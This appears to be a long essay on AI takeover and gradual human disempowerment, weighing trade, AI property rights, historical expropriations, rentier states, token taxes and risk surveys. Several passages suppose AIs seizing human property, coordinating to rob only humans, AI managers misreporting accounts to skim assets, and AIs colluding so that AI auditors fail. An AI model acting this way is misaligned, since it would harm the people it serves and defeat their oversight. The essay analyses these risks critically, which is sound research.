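The total value of trade also depends on how much the AIs care about the future, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose they value a gain 5% less for each year they wait. Trade that brings them G a year forever is then worth G ÷ 0.05 today.

| AIs' yearly gain from trade | Value today | How sure AIs must be that humans won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | More than 6% |
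| 500 | 10,000 | More than 17% |
| 300 | 6,000 | More than 50% |
| 250 | 5,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 50 | 1,000 | Even certainty is not enough |

With these numbers, trade protects humans only while it brings the AIs more than 250 a year, or 5% of what they would gain from a successful attack. This may be too optimistic, because the model treats conquest as a one-time gain and trade as a yearly one. An AI that seized a mine could keep working it. If the mine earned more each year than trade with its former owners did, trade would not protect those owners, no matter how far ahead the AI planned.

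Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails once humans have nothing to offer. Buying human land and minerals would keep AIs peaceful only until they had bought what they wanted, so human labour has to stay valuable in the long run. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep it valuable. An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so that it could spend all its own time on primes. But an AI can copy itself, so its time may not be scarce. If energy is scarce, and a person uses more of it than a machine doing the same job, the AI has no reason to hire the person. The scheme is also not designed for AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since they might not need people or have any reason to fear them.

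Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each side had something to gain from the other, but AIs may have nothing to gain from people who can no longer earn a wage.

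### Why the other states don't rob Alaska

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs might respect the property of people who do no useful work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. He pictures many kinds of AI that earn wages, save and invest, while humans live on income from land and companies.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, leaving out federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. They don't do this partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those whose property was never touched would find less to buy. He expects AIs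 to reason the same way about robbing humans, as long as they own property themselves.

As evidence, Guive Assadi points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output had fallen by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't account for all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running farms and factories, whereas taking it from people who only collect dividends would not directly stop any work.

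Filan similarly objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, but humans in this future would produce nothing, and AIs could easily decide that only those who work may own things. Assadi replied that AI progress will continue, so an AI that works today will eventually be an idle owner too. Suppose there are weak, medium and strong AIs. If the strong ones rob humans for being useless, the weak ones can see that they will be useless themselves in a few years, so they have reason to oppose taking property from those who don't work.

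The very best AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they might still depend on weaker ones. Filan imagined the best AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones 40%. If the weaker AIs thought they might be robbed, they could strike or demand higher pay. But unlike any human conqueror, the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own hardware first, and the two men left the question open.

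The more humans own, the stronger AIs' fear of being next has to be to stop them from stealing it. Let H be everything humans own, A everything AIs own, and *q* the extra probability that the AIs will later lose A because they set the precedent. The AIs come out ahead by stealing everything when H is greater than *q*A. If humans own a fifth of all wealth, the AIs will hold back only if *q* is above 25%. If humans own a thousandth, *q* has to be only about 0.1%. Human property would therefore become safer as humans' share of wealth shrank, because AIs would have less to gain from taking it and more of their own to lose. The danger is greatest early on, when humans still own a lot and AIs have only just become able to take it.

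Assadi's proposal would not preserve a large human share of property. He told Filan that AIs would end up controlling most property almost regardless of what humans do, because they would earn more and invest their earnings. Property rights would protect only what humans still owned.

### Could AIs agree to rob only humans?

The fear of being robbed next restrains AIs only if they cannot be sure that the robbery will stop with humans. A single AI that could do everything itself would have no such fear. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to the most discussed route to such an AI, in which software improves itself explosively. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software, even though the AIs would have no time to build more chips or collect much new data.

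A group of AIs could also act almost as one if they were good enough at making binding agreements. Assadi doubts that they would be. Even perfectly rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to guarantee that they will keep promises. AIs could show one another their code, but neural networks are too opaque for this to prove much. They might jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one party could secretly give it a back door.

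Filan pointed out that language lets humans coordinate in ways other animals can't, and that another leap of that size could leave humans in the position of ants. Assadi thinks the main reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans could still understand simple contracts. He said Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though the man may have no idea how Amazon's legal structures or software work. But Amazon has to obey courts and police it doesn't control, and the AIs in this scenario might control both.

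Filan also asked why people who expect powerful AI still eat meat. If the fear of a stronger successor made the strong treat the weak better, these people should already be setting a good example. He guessed that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi answered that animals do not respect one another's lives either, and that most people have not yet thought about how AIs might judge them. He added that perhaps he should become vegetarian again.

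A few AIs might steal from humans even if nearly all respected human property. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of stealing from humans and that one successful theft could set off others. If 200 AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. The other AIs might punish the thief to protect the system, but only if they saw theft from humans as a threat to themselves.

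### Taking most of it

AIs would have much less fear of losing their own property next if they took most human property and left the rest than if they took everything. Rich countries collect about a third of national income in taxes, and people keep working and investing because they know roughly what the government will take. AIs could agree on a similarly limited rule that would never apply to them, such as a maximum area of farmland per person.

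As an invented example, suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and AIs own 99%. If taking everything humans own raises the AIs' risk of losing their own property by 2 percentage points, the AIs gain 1% of all wealth but lose about 2% on average, so they don't take it. If taking nine-tenths of it under a limited rule raises that risk by only 0.2 points, they gain 0.9% and lose about 0.2%, so they come out ahead. The same caution that stops AIs from taking everything could therefore still let them take most of it.

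Assadi describes a historical plan of this kind. Thomas Jefferson thought Native Americans needed so much land because their hunting and farming produced little food per acre. If they took up modern farming, he reasoned, the United States could have most of their land without harming them. Assadi told Filan that Native Americans might then have needed about 10% of their land. He called the plan a "semi-coerced sale", with ploughs and training as payment. He considers it economically rational but does not claim it was just.

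AIs could make humans a similar offer, supplying crops that yield ten times as much and taking nine-tenths of the farmland. Everyone would eat as well as before. But a second tenfold improvement would justify a second cut, leaving 1% of the original land, and a third would leave 0.1%. By this reasoning, AIs could keep taking land as long as people had enough to live on, and people would have less to bargain with after each cut. People could also go hungry if AIs took the land before the new crops were ready.

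Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and thinks a war between humans and AIs might end with humans keeping less than they were due, "but we still get something". He puts the risk of extinction, slavery or something similar at roughly 5–10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Filan had asked only about outcomes that bad, so these estimates don't cover a settlement in which humans kept a tenth of their property and lived on it.

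### What happened to weaker peoples

Assadi argues that conquerors rarely take everything. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, and Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles. According to a story he tells, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and use the country as pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these conquerors needed subjects to farm, pay taxes or help them govern. An AI that had no use for human labour would be more like settlers who wanted land but not the people on it.

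The Cherokees of the American South-East took up modern farming and adopted a system of government similar to the American one, as Jefferson wanted. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's government set out to remove the Cherokees. Assadi blames Jackson's racism and the lack of police to keep settlers out. He argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.

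The Cherokees had treaties with the federal government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory, but they were still forced to move to what is now Oklahoma. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokees died during the removal. Georgia distributed their land to white citizens by lottery, and the winners had no reason to fear that they would be next, because everyone understood that the policy applied to Native Americans. Trust collapsed among the other tribes, but property among white Americans stayed secure. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans just as clearly, and so could seize human property without making their own less secure.

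The federal government now holds about 56 million acres, roughly 2.5% of the country's land, in trust for tribes and their members. So the expropriation of Native Americans as a whole was nearly total.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there when British settlement began in 1803. As sheep farmers spread over the hunting grounds, the two sides fought a war that killed more than 200 colonists and far more Aboriginal people. The colonial government then moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where disease killed many. By 1847 only 47 were left there. Other Aboriginal families survived elsewhere, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

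Assadi attributes this outcome to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system or any Tasmanian authority the British could negotiate with. He expects AIs to be less dangerous than the settlers because they would develop gradually inside human institutions. Humans would own nearly everything at the start, and the first AIs would learn from human writing and work under human law. AIs would also not bring new diseases by accident, and they could build in deserts or in space, whereas the settlers needed grassland.

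These differences make the Tasmanian case a weak guide to what AIs would do, though the war there does show that a weaker group can inflict real losses and still lose almost everything. The Cherokee case is harder to dismiss, because the Cherokee had decades of contact with the United States, shared a legal system with it and won in its Supreme Court, but none of this protected them when Americans wanted their land.

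### Owners who no longer run anything

Humans could lose their property even if nobody stole it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge considers the hope that humanity will become a class of rentiers, people who live on income from property, while AIs do the work. He thinks this is possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But he does not expect this by default in a competitive AI economy, even if humans start out owning all the capital. He worries that owners who contribute nothing tend to lose control to those who run their assets.

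AIs running a company could gradually take much of its wealth from the human shareholders. The AIs would choose the projects, write the accounts and advise the owners on how to vote. If they kept an extra 2% of the assets each year for their own purposes, the owners might not understand enough to object. After a century, the owners would have only about 13% of what they would otherwise have had. If the company had grown quickly, the owners might still be rich and not notice that anything was wrong.

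Political rulers have lost power in a similar way. The Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their throne for decades after their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, had taken over the government. In 751 one of these officials, Pippin, deposed the last Merovingian and made himself king.

On the other hand, many people today live off property that others manage, and most of them do not lose it. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* noted on LessWrong that 7% of American tax returns include rental income, and estimated that more than 1% of Americans could easily live off land rents. These owners can dismiss a bad manager, hire an accountant to check the books and sue if money goes missing. After full automation, the new manager, the accountant and perhaps the judge would all be AIs. Using one AI to check another would work as long as the two did not collude.

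Another reader agreed with Millidge that humanity will probably lose power even if AI advances peacefully and gradually, but denied that this has to be bad. The reader thought objections to it often come from loyalty to the human species.

### Taxes people cannot pay

A family that owns its land outright is safe from dilution, but a land tax would remove this protection. Suppose the family's land is worth $100,000 and the tax is 1% of its value each year. The family's annual income is $20,000 and grows 5% a year, while demand from AIs raises the price of land 10% a year.

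| Years | Value of the land | Tax | Family's income | Share of income taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% |
| 25 | $1.1 million | $11,000 | $68,000 | 16% |
| 50 | $11.7 million | $117,000 | $229,000 | 51% |
| 65 | $49 million | $490,000 | $477,000 | 103% |

After about 64 years the tax takes the family's entire income, although the rate has never changed. The family can sell the land for tens of millions of dollars, so it will not be poor in the ordinary sense. But it then has to rent a home, and if rents keep rising by 10% a year, the money may not last. Charges for water, minerals or energy could have the same effect if they rose faster than people's incomes.

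Taxes of this kind also charge every owner the same rate, so they give AIs no reason to fear setting a precedent for robbery, which is the fear that Assadi expects to restrain them. An AI that earns a great deal from its land can easily pay, while a family that only lives on its land cannot, so humans could lose their land without anyone intending it.

Native Americans lost land in this way after the wars ended. From 1887 the federal government divided many reservations into private plots and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. At first it held the plots in trust, free of tax. When the trust ended, owners owed property tax, and many with little cash income lost their land over unpaid taxes or sold it cheaply. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

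A government could prevent this by exempting a basic amount of land or letting people postpone the tax until they sold the land or died. It could also divide the revenue equally among all citizens, so that a family with an average plot got back about as much as it paid. These protections would depend on a government that still had some reason to look after people who produced nothing.

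## Would governments still provide for people whose work they no longer need?

Governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because they need healthy, educated people to work, pay taxes and fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that once AI can do these things instead, people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI plans to seize power and every AI follows its user's instructions.

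People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because an institution that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

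Companies mostly make what people want because people have most of the money. Household spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received around 60% of the country's income for over a century. If wages collapsed, companies would have little reason to make things for people who had lived on wages. They might increasingly sell to firms run by AIs, which would buy chips and electricity instead of food. Kulveit and colleagues fear that supply chains for human goods could then break down. A factory that makes insulin needs glass vials and refrigerated lorries, and the suppliers of both need enough customers to stay in business. Entertainment would probably stay cheap because it takes little except computing, so people might have plenty of films but struggle to get medicine.

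AI could begin to displace workers before it can do their work. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to spend those years training as a radiologist, and the resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear along with them. But AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, so a harmful idea might spread without a healthy human community. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models then took on the same character with a little prompting.

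People could lose their income if ideas about fairness change. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that using an acre of land to support ten or a hundred people might come to seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could run millions of virtual beings.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government spends £10 billion on schools, which eventually raise their pupils' output by £50 billion. If it taxes that increase at 30%, it gets £15 billion back. If AI did nearly all the work and the same schools raised output by only £2 billion, the government would get back £0.6 billion. It might still fund the schools because voters want them or ministers care about children, but closing the schools would save it money.

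Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another, for instance by having the state redistribute the money that employers no longer pay people, only moves the problem. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. Once citizens depend on the government's payments instead, they have to keep the government friendly. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win rules that let them automate more.

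### One country, step by step

In the hypothetical country of Corland, output starts at 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. The government taxes all income, including profits and rent, at 30%.

| Stage | Output | Wages | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 100 | 60 | 30 | 60% |
| AI does much of the office work | 200 | 60 | 60 | 30% |
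| AI does most work | 500 | 25 | 150 | 5% |
| AI does nearly all work | 1,000 | 5 | 300 | 0.5% |

At the second stage, few people complain. Total wages have not fallen, tax revenue has doubled, and the government builds better hospitals. But it now gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on profits and rent, much of it from a few AI companies. The finance minister therefore takes it seriously when one of them threatens to move its data centres abroad.

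By the third stage, workers have lost more than half their wages. The government introduces a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It costs 50 units, a third of all revenue, and together with the remaining wages it leaves people with more money than they had before AI. At the fourth stage, the government raises the payment to 60 units, only a fifth of its revenue. People live well, but they now depend on the government for almost all their income while providing almost none of its revenue.

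Then a rival country starts spending heavily on AI for its armed forces. Corland's finance ministry proposes cutting the basic income from 60 units to 40 and spending the difference on defence. Before AI, a cut that large would have reduced tax revenue by leaving workers sicker and less productive, but now revenue stays the same. The opposition campaigns against the cut and wins the next election, but keeps the cut because it faces the same rival. Duvenaud expects competition to constrain every party in this way, so he does not think the danger depends on which party is in power.

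Citizens might also turn on one another. Duvenaud compares people who live on a fixed pot of money to baby birds in a nest, where food for one is less food for the rest. Parents might argue that single people need less, and long-settled families might demand that newcomers get nothing. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, so tolerating other people's choices would cost citizens more than it does now. Duvenaud accepts that people could instead campaign together for a larger pot.

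Corland could easily reverse the cut, which would take only 2% of its output. Whether it does depends on what its leaders want and whether anyone can pressure them.

### Why strikes and revolts would lose force

Before AI, a month-long general strike in Corland stops almost everything, and the government loses about a twelfth of its yearly revenue. At the last stage, the same strike costs it only the tax on a month's wages, about 0.04% of its yearly revenue.

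Revolts have often succeeded because soldiers would not fight their own people. In the Philippines in 1986, troops refused to attack the crowds protecting a group of rebel officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. A government with automated police and weapons might never face such a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government find and break up a protest movement before it became large enough to matter.

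Governments would also have a stronger motive to restrict protest. Duvenaud points out that a country can tolerate blocked roads while most protesters have jobs to go back to. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, and had AI to help them organise, he thinks a state that allowed as much disruption as states do today would collapse. Governments also let people move around freely because the economy needs them to get to work, and that reason would disappear.

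Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently, because an automated state could neglect their basic needs and keep growing. In the past, a state that neglected those needs eventually weakened itself, since it relied on its people to farm, fight and govern.

The argument holds only if almost everything is automated, including the army and the police. If a government still relies on even a few thousand human technicians and officers, some of them can refuse to obey. Developers could also build automated forces to refuse illegal orders, but that would protect people only as long as nobody could rewrite the law or the AI's instructions without the public's consent.

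### Rule by a few people

Someone has to decide what the automated forces do. If that person is a president, a general or the head of an AI company, a handful of people could rule without the loyal police and officials that even totalitarian governments have needed.

Such rulers could also seize private wealth. Governments usually hesitate to do this because they need private investors and managers, but a state that owned the AI could use it to replace both.

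Oil provides a precedent for governments seizing data centres. Andersen and Ross (2014) describe in *The big oil change* how almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies, mostly between 1973 and 1976. Governments that had collected taxes and royalties from the companies could then sell the oil themselves. Like an oil field, a finished data centre cannot be moved abroad. If Corland's government took over the country's data centres, it would no longer need to keep investors happy. Citizens who had planned to live on shares in AI companies would then depend on the basic income like everyone else.

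How well people lived would then depend on what the rulers wanted. Corland's rulers could give the population 60 units, as much as all workers earned before AI, and still control 94% of the country's output. Most people care at least a little about others, which gives human rulers a reason to be generous that an indifferent AI would lack. But human rulers can also want revenge or enjoy being feared. They might give most citizens a comfortable pension and let a hated minority go hungry.

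### What happens in states that live on oil

Some governments already tax their citizens little and live largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, a term that goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy argued that such governments become more independent of their citizens because they can afford to bribe some critics and suppress others. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a preview of governments that live on AI profits.

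The comparison is weaker than some writers suggest. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is very hard to believe of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries, a category that started at just under $14,000 of national income per person in its July 2025 list. An average can hide a lot of poverty, especially among migrant workers, but it would be strange if most citizens of such countries were destitute. Qatar, which pays its citizens generous pensions, is an even clearer counterexample.

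Equatorial Guinea fits the claim much better. The National's *Myths and truths of the resource curse* reports a World Bank estimate from the boom years that put average income above $30,000, higher than in Saudi Arabia and Oman, while more than 70% of the population lived in poverty. The country ranked 30th for income but 136th on the Human Development Index, which also counts health and education.

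Oil money allows a government to neglect its people but does not force it to. Resource-rich countries grow more slowly on average, but *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) focuses more on the differences among them. Nigeria and Venezuela have done badly, while Norway and Botswana have done well.

Researchers disagree more about whether oil weakens people's political power. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) finds no such effect in data going back as far as 1800. It compares each country with its own past, because oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil.

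Andersen and Ross reran this analysis on the same data and found that the pattern changed around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic about as often as other dictatorships. After 1980, those with less than $100 became democratic more than twice as often as those with more, and about five times as often if the cut-off is $500. They attribute the change to governments seizing oil operations from foreign companies in the 1970s. Until then, the companies had kept most of the profits, so oil did little to free governments from depending on their citizens. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to governments or to private owners.

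Smith and Waldner doubt that the pattern holds worldwide. They find it almost entirely among the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and it disappears when they correct for the fact that the small Gulf states are in the data only because they survived. Latin America's oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and Indonesia democratised too. Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

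Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democratic, so it provides little evidence about whether a democracy would stop being one. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has stayed one. But Norwegians still work, pay income tax and serve in the army, which gives them influence over their government. Full automation would remove that influence, so Norway's success is only mildly reassuring.

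The Gulf monarchies' generosity may not carry over either, because their rulers pay partly to prevent unrest. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced roughly $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler with automated police would have less to fear from an uprising and so less reason to pay to prevent one.

### Would people let this happen?

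People would probably resist long before they became powerless. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, each loss of influence leads to the next, while the people affected mostly do nothing to stop it. Jedlička thinks people who saw what was coming would organise against it, and that fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrived. Responses would also vary between countries. He expects the European Union, with its strong protections for workers, to absorb job losses better than the United States might.

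He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. On the other side, he imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the technology and who defend its spread.

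Jedlička's criticism makes it much less likely that people would lose power without resisting, but their resistance could still fail. He concedes that the Luddites had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while people's work is still needed, but many people may not yet see a reason to resist then. A country that slowed down might also fall behind a rival that did not, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power.

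Another objection is that losing influence would not change most people's lives much. A typical worker already has no say over interest rates, new technology or what appears on her phone, and her vote almost never decides an election. If her income rises and her hospital improves, she may not care whether a human or an AI runs the health ministry. Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as a warning, because they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution despite their land and political connections. But many of their descendants live far more comfortably than they did, with antibiotics and central heating.

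People can live well without power, as this objection says. But the worker's hospital is good partly because millions of people like her can vote out a government that closes it, and because employers want her back at work. She benefits from their influence even if she never votes. The aristocrats lost their privileges in a country that still needed its people, so their descendants were protected along with everyone else. An automated state might have no reason to maintain those protections.

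Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who do no work, but pensioners vote, and workers support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Foreign aid better shows how generous governments are to people with no influence, and rich countries typically spend about 0.3% of their national income on it. If Corland spent that proportion on its own citizens at the last stage, they would get 3 units, a twentieth of what workers earned before AI. Output would have to grow another twentyfold before the same percentage replaced their old wages.

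### Could people's own AIs protect them?

If AI systems do what their users want, citizens could use them too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for humans to follow. A delegate could read a 10,000-page budget overnight, notice that it froze the basic income while rents rose, and help millions of people agree on a response.

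Duvenaud doubts that this would be enough. He thinks governments would keep the most capable systems for themselves and would not let citizens have AIs powerful enough to organise a coup, or even an effective protest. If every group had an equally good delegate, each would argue for a larger share of the same resources. Delegates would also face the same problem as people in Corland, because even the best negotiator needs something to offer or withhold.

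Honest AI advisers could help much more at the second stage, when the government still gets 30% of its revenue from wages and a strike still hurts. They could warn people that their bargaining power was about to disappear and urge them to secure legal rights and shares in AI companies first. Duvenaud replies that people often see a disaster coming and still fail to act together, as they have before major wars. Good advice would make that failure less likely, but competition between countries would still push each of them to automate.

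### Taxing AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which would let governments raise money wherever people use AI. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that price. At 10%, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, so a chatbot that one business supplied to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would also be exempt.

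The proposal's main attraction is that the customer's country would collect the money, even if the company and its data centres were elsewhere. Argentina could tax AI use by Argentines without owning any AI companies. This could help people in countries that would otherwise depend on foreign charity. But when European countries taxed American digital companies similarly, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that a large group of countries introduce the tax together.

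Collecting it would be difficult because companies could report fewer tokens than they sold, and outsiders cannot yet check the numbers reliably. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to audit the companies from outside and, if that fails, to charge a standard rate for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the models themselves. Only this last method would work at present. None of the methods yet covers a firm that runs a free model on its own computers.

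Irwin and colleagues prefer their tax to one on computing operations because doubling a model's efficiency would halve the tax on operations but leave theirs unchanged. This is true only if the price of a token stays the same, because their tax is a percentage of that price. If competition halved the price, the tax on each token would halve too.

The larger problem for people in Corland is that the tax falls on consumers. If they spent their entire basic income of 60 units on AI services, a 10% tax would raise at most 6 units. Rich owners and foreign visitors would add something, but most of the AI economy at that stage would be sales between businesses, which the tax exempts. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for an earlier period, when people still do most of the consuming, and it could raise useful revenue then. A government that had to support everyone would also need to tax profits,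 land or AI companies' sales to one another.

### Making a basic income harder to cut

A token tax also doesn't increase people's bargaining power, because a government funded by taxing AI use still does not need its citizens' work. A basic income has the same weakness. Even a democracy whose people still work can cut such a payment. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible, and some later dividends were much larger.

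Cuts might be less likely if the constitution guaranteed every adult a payment equal to the same fixed percentage of national output. No group could then gain by arguing that another deserved less, which would remove much of the fight that Duvenaud expects, and everyone would have the same interest in defending the percentage. A government could still change or ignore the constitution, so people would need a way to stop it.

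One way would be to keep humans in jobs that give them a veto, for instance by requiring human officers to approve any use of force against citizens. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, along with limits on what AIs may own, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Waiting for human approval slows a country down, and the longer the delays, the more tempted its leaders will be to evade the rule.

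## How likely are these outcomes?

Most published estimates of AI risk do not distinguish between humans surviving with few resources and humans dying. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* had assumed that nearly everyone who feared misaligned AI expected it to kill all of humanity. After reading the comments, the reader doubted this and no longer knew whether people used "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of disaster, to mean the chance of misaligned AI, the chance that everyone dies, or the chance of any very bad outcome.

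### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

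These answers do not show how likely people are to survive with little. A respondent could answer 10% because they see a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and expect no lasting harm otherwise, or because they are sure that people will survive but see a 10% chance that they permanently lose control of their future. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether a comfortable life without power is "similarly" severe to extinction. Those who thought it wasn't would have left it out, so the 10% is not an upper limit on the probability of surviving with little.

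The question was vaguer in earlier years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave probabilities for five long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst effect was 5%, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the same figure for 2022. A researcher who expected people to live well on a tiny share of resources could have put that future in almost any of the five categories.

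Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and got replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the concern that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes a large bias less likely, but the opinions of people who never replied are unknown. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. At a public event at Harvard, the mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event began.

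*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question. That answer matches the researchers' median, but it is not independent evidence, since the models learned from what people have written.

### Forecasts of extinction alone

In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave about 0.4%.

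Some researchers at AI companies give much higher figures, several of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told interviewers the risk was at least 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers say they found people through their own contacts and that their sample is not representative.

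Subtracting one of these figures from AI Impacts' 10% would not give the probability of surviving with little, because different people answered different questions about different periods.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates extinction and AI control of resources separately. He takes past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the spread of humans among other animals or the growth of governments and companies, and measures how often they ended in extinction and how large a share of resources the newcomers took. Depending on how he combines the cases, his average is about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070 and about 16% to 26% for AI control of the resources humans now have.

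The extinction figure depends heavily on which cases he includes. No invention has wiped out humanity, so for inventions he uses a standard rule for events that have not yet happened. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). This gives about 6% if seven past inventions count as threatening and about 0.6% if 81 do.

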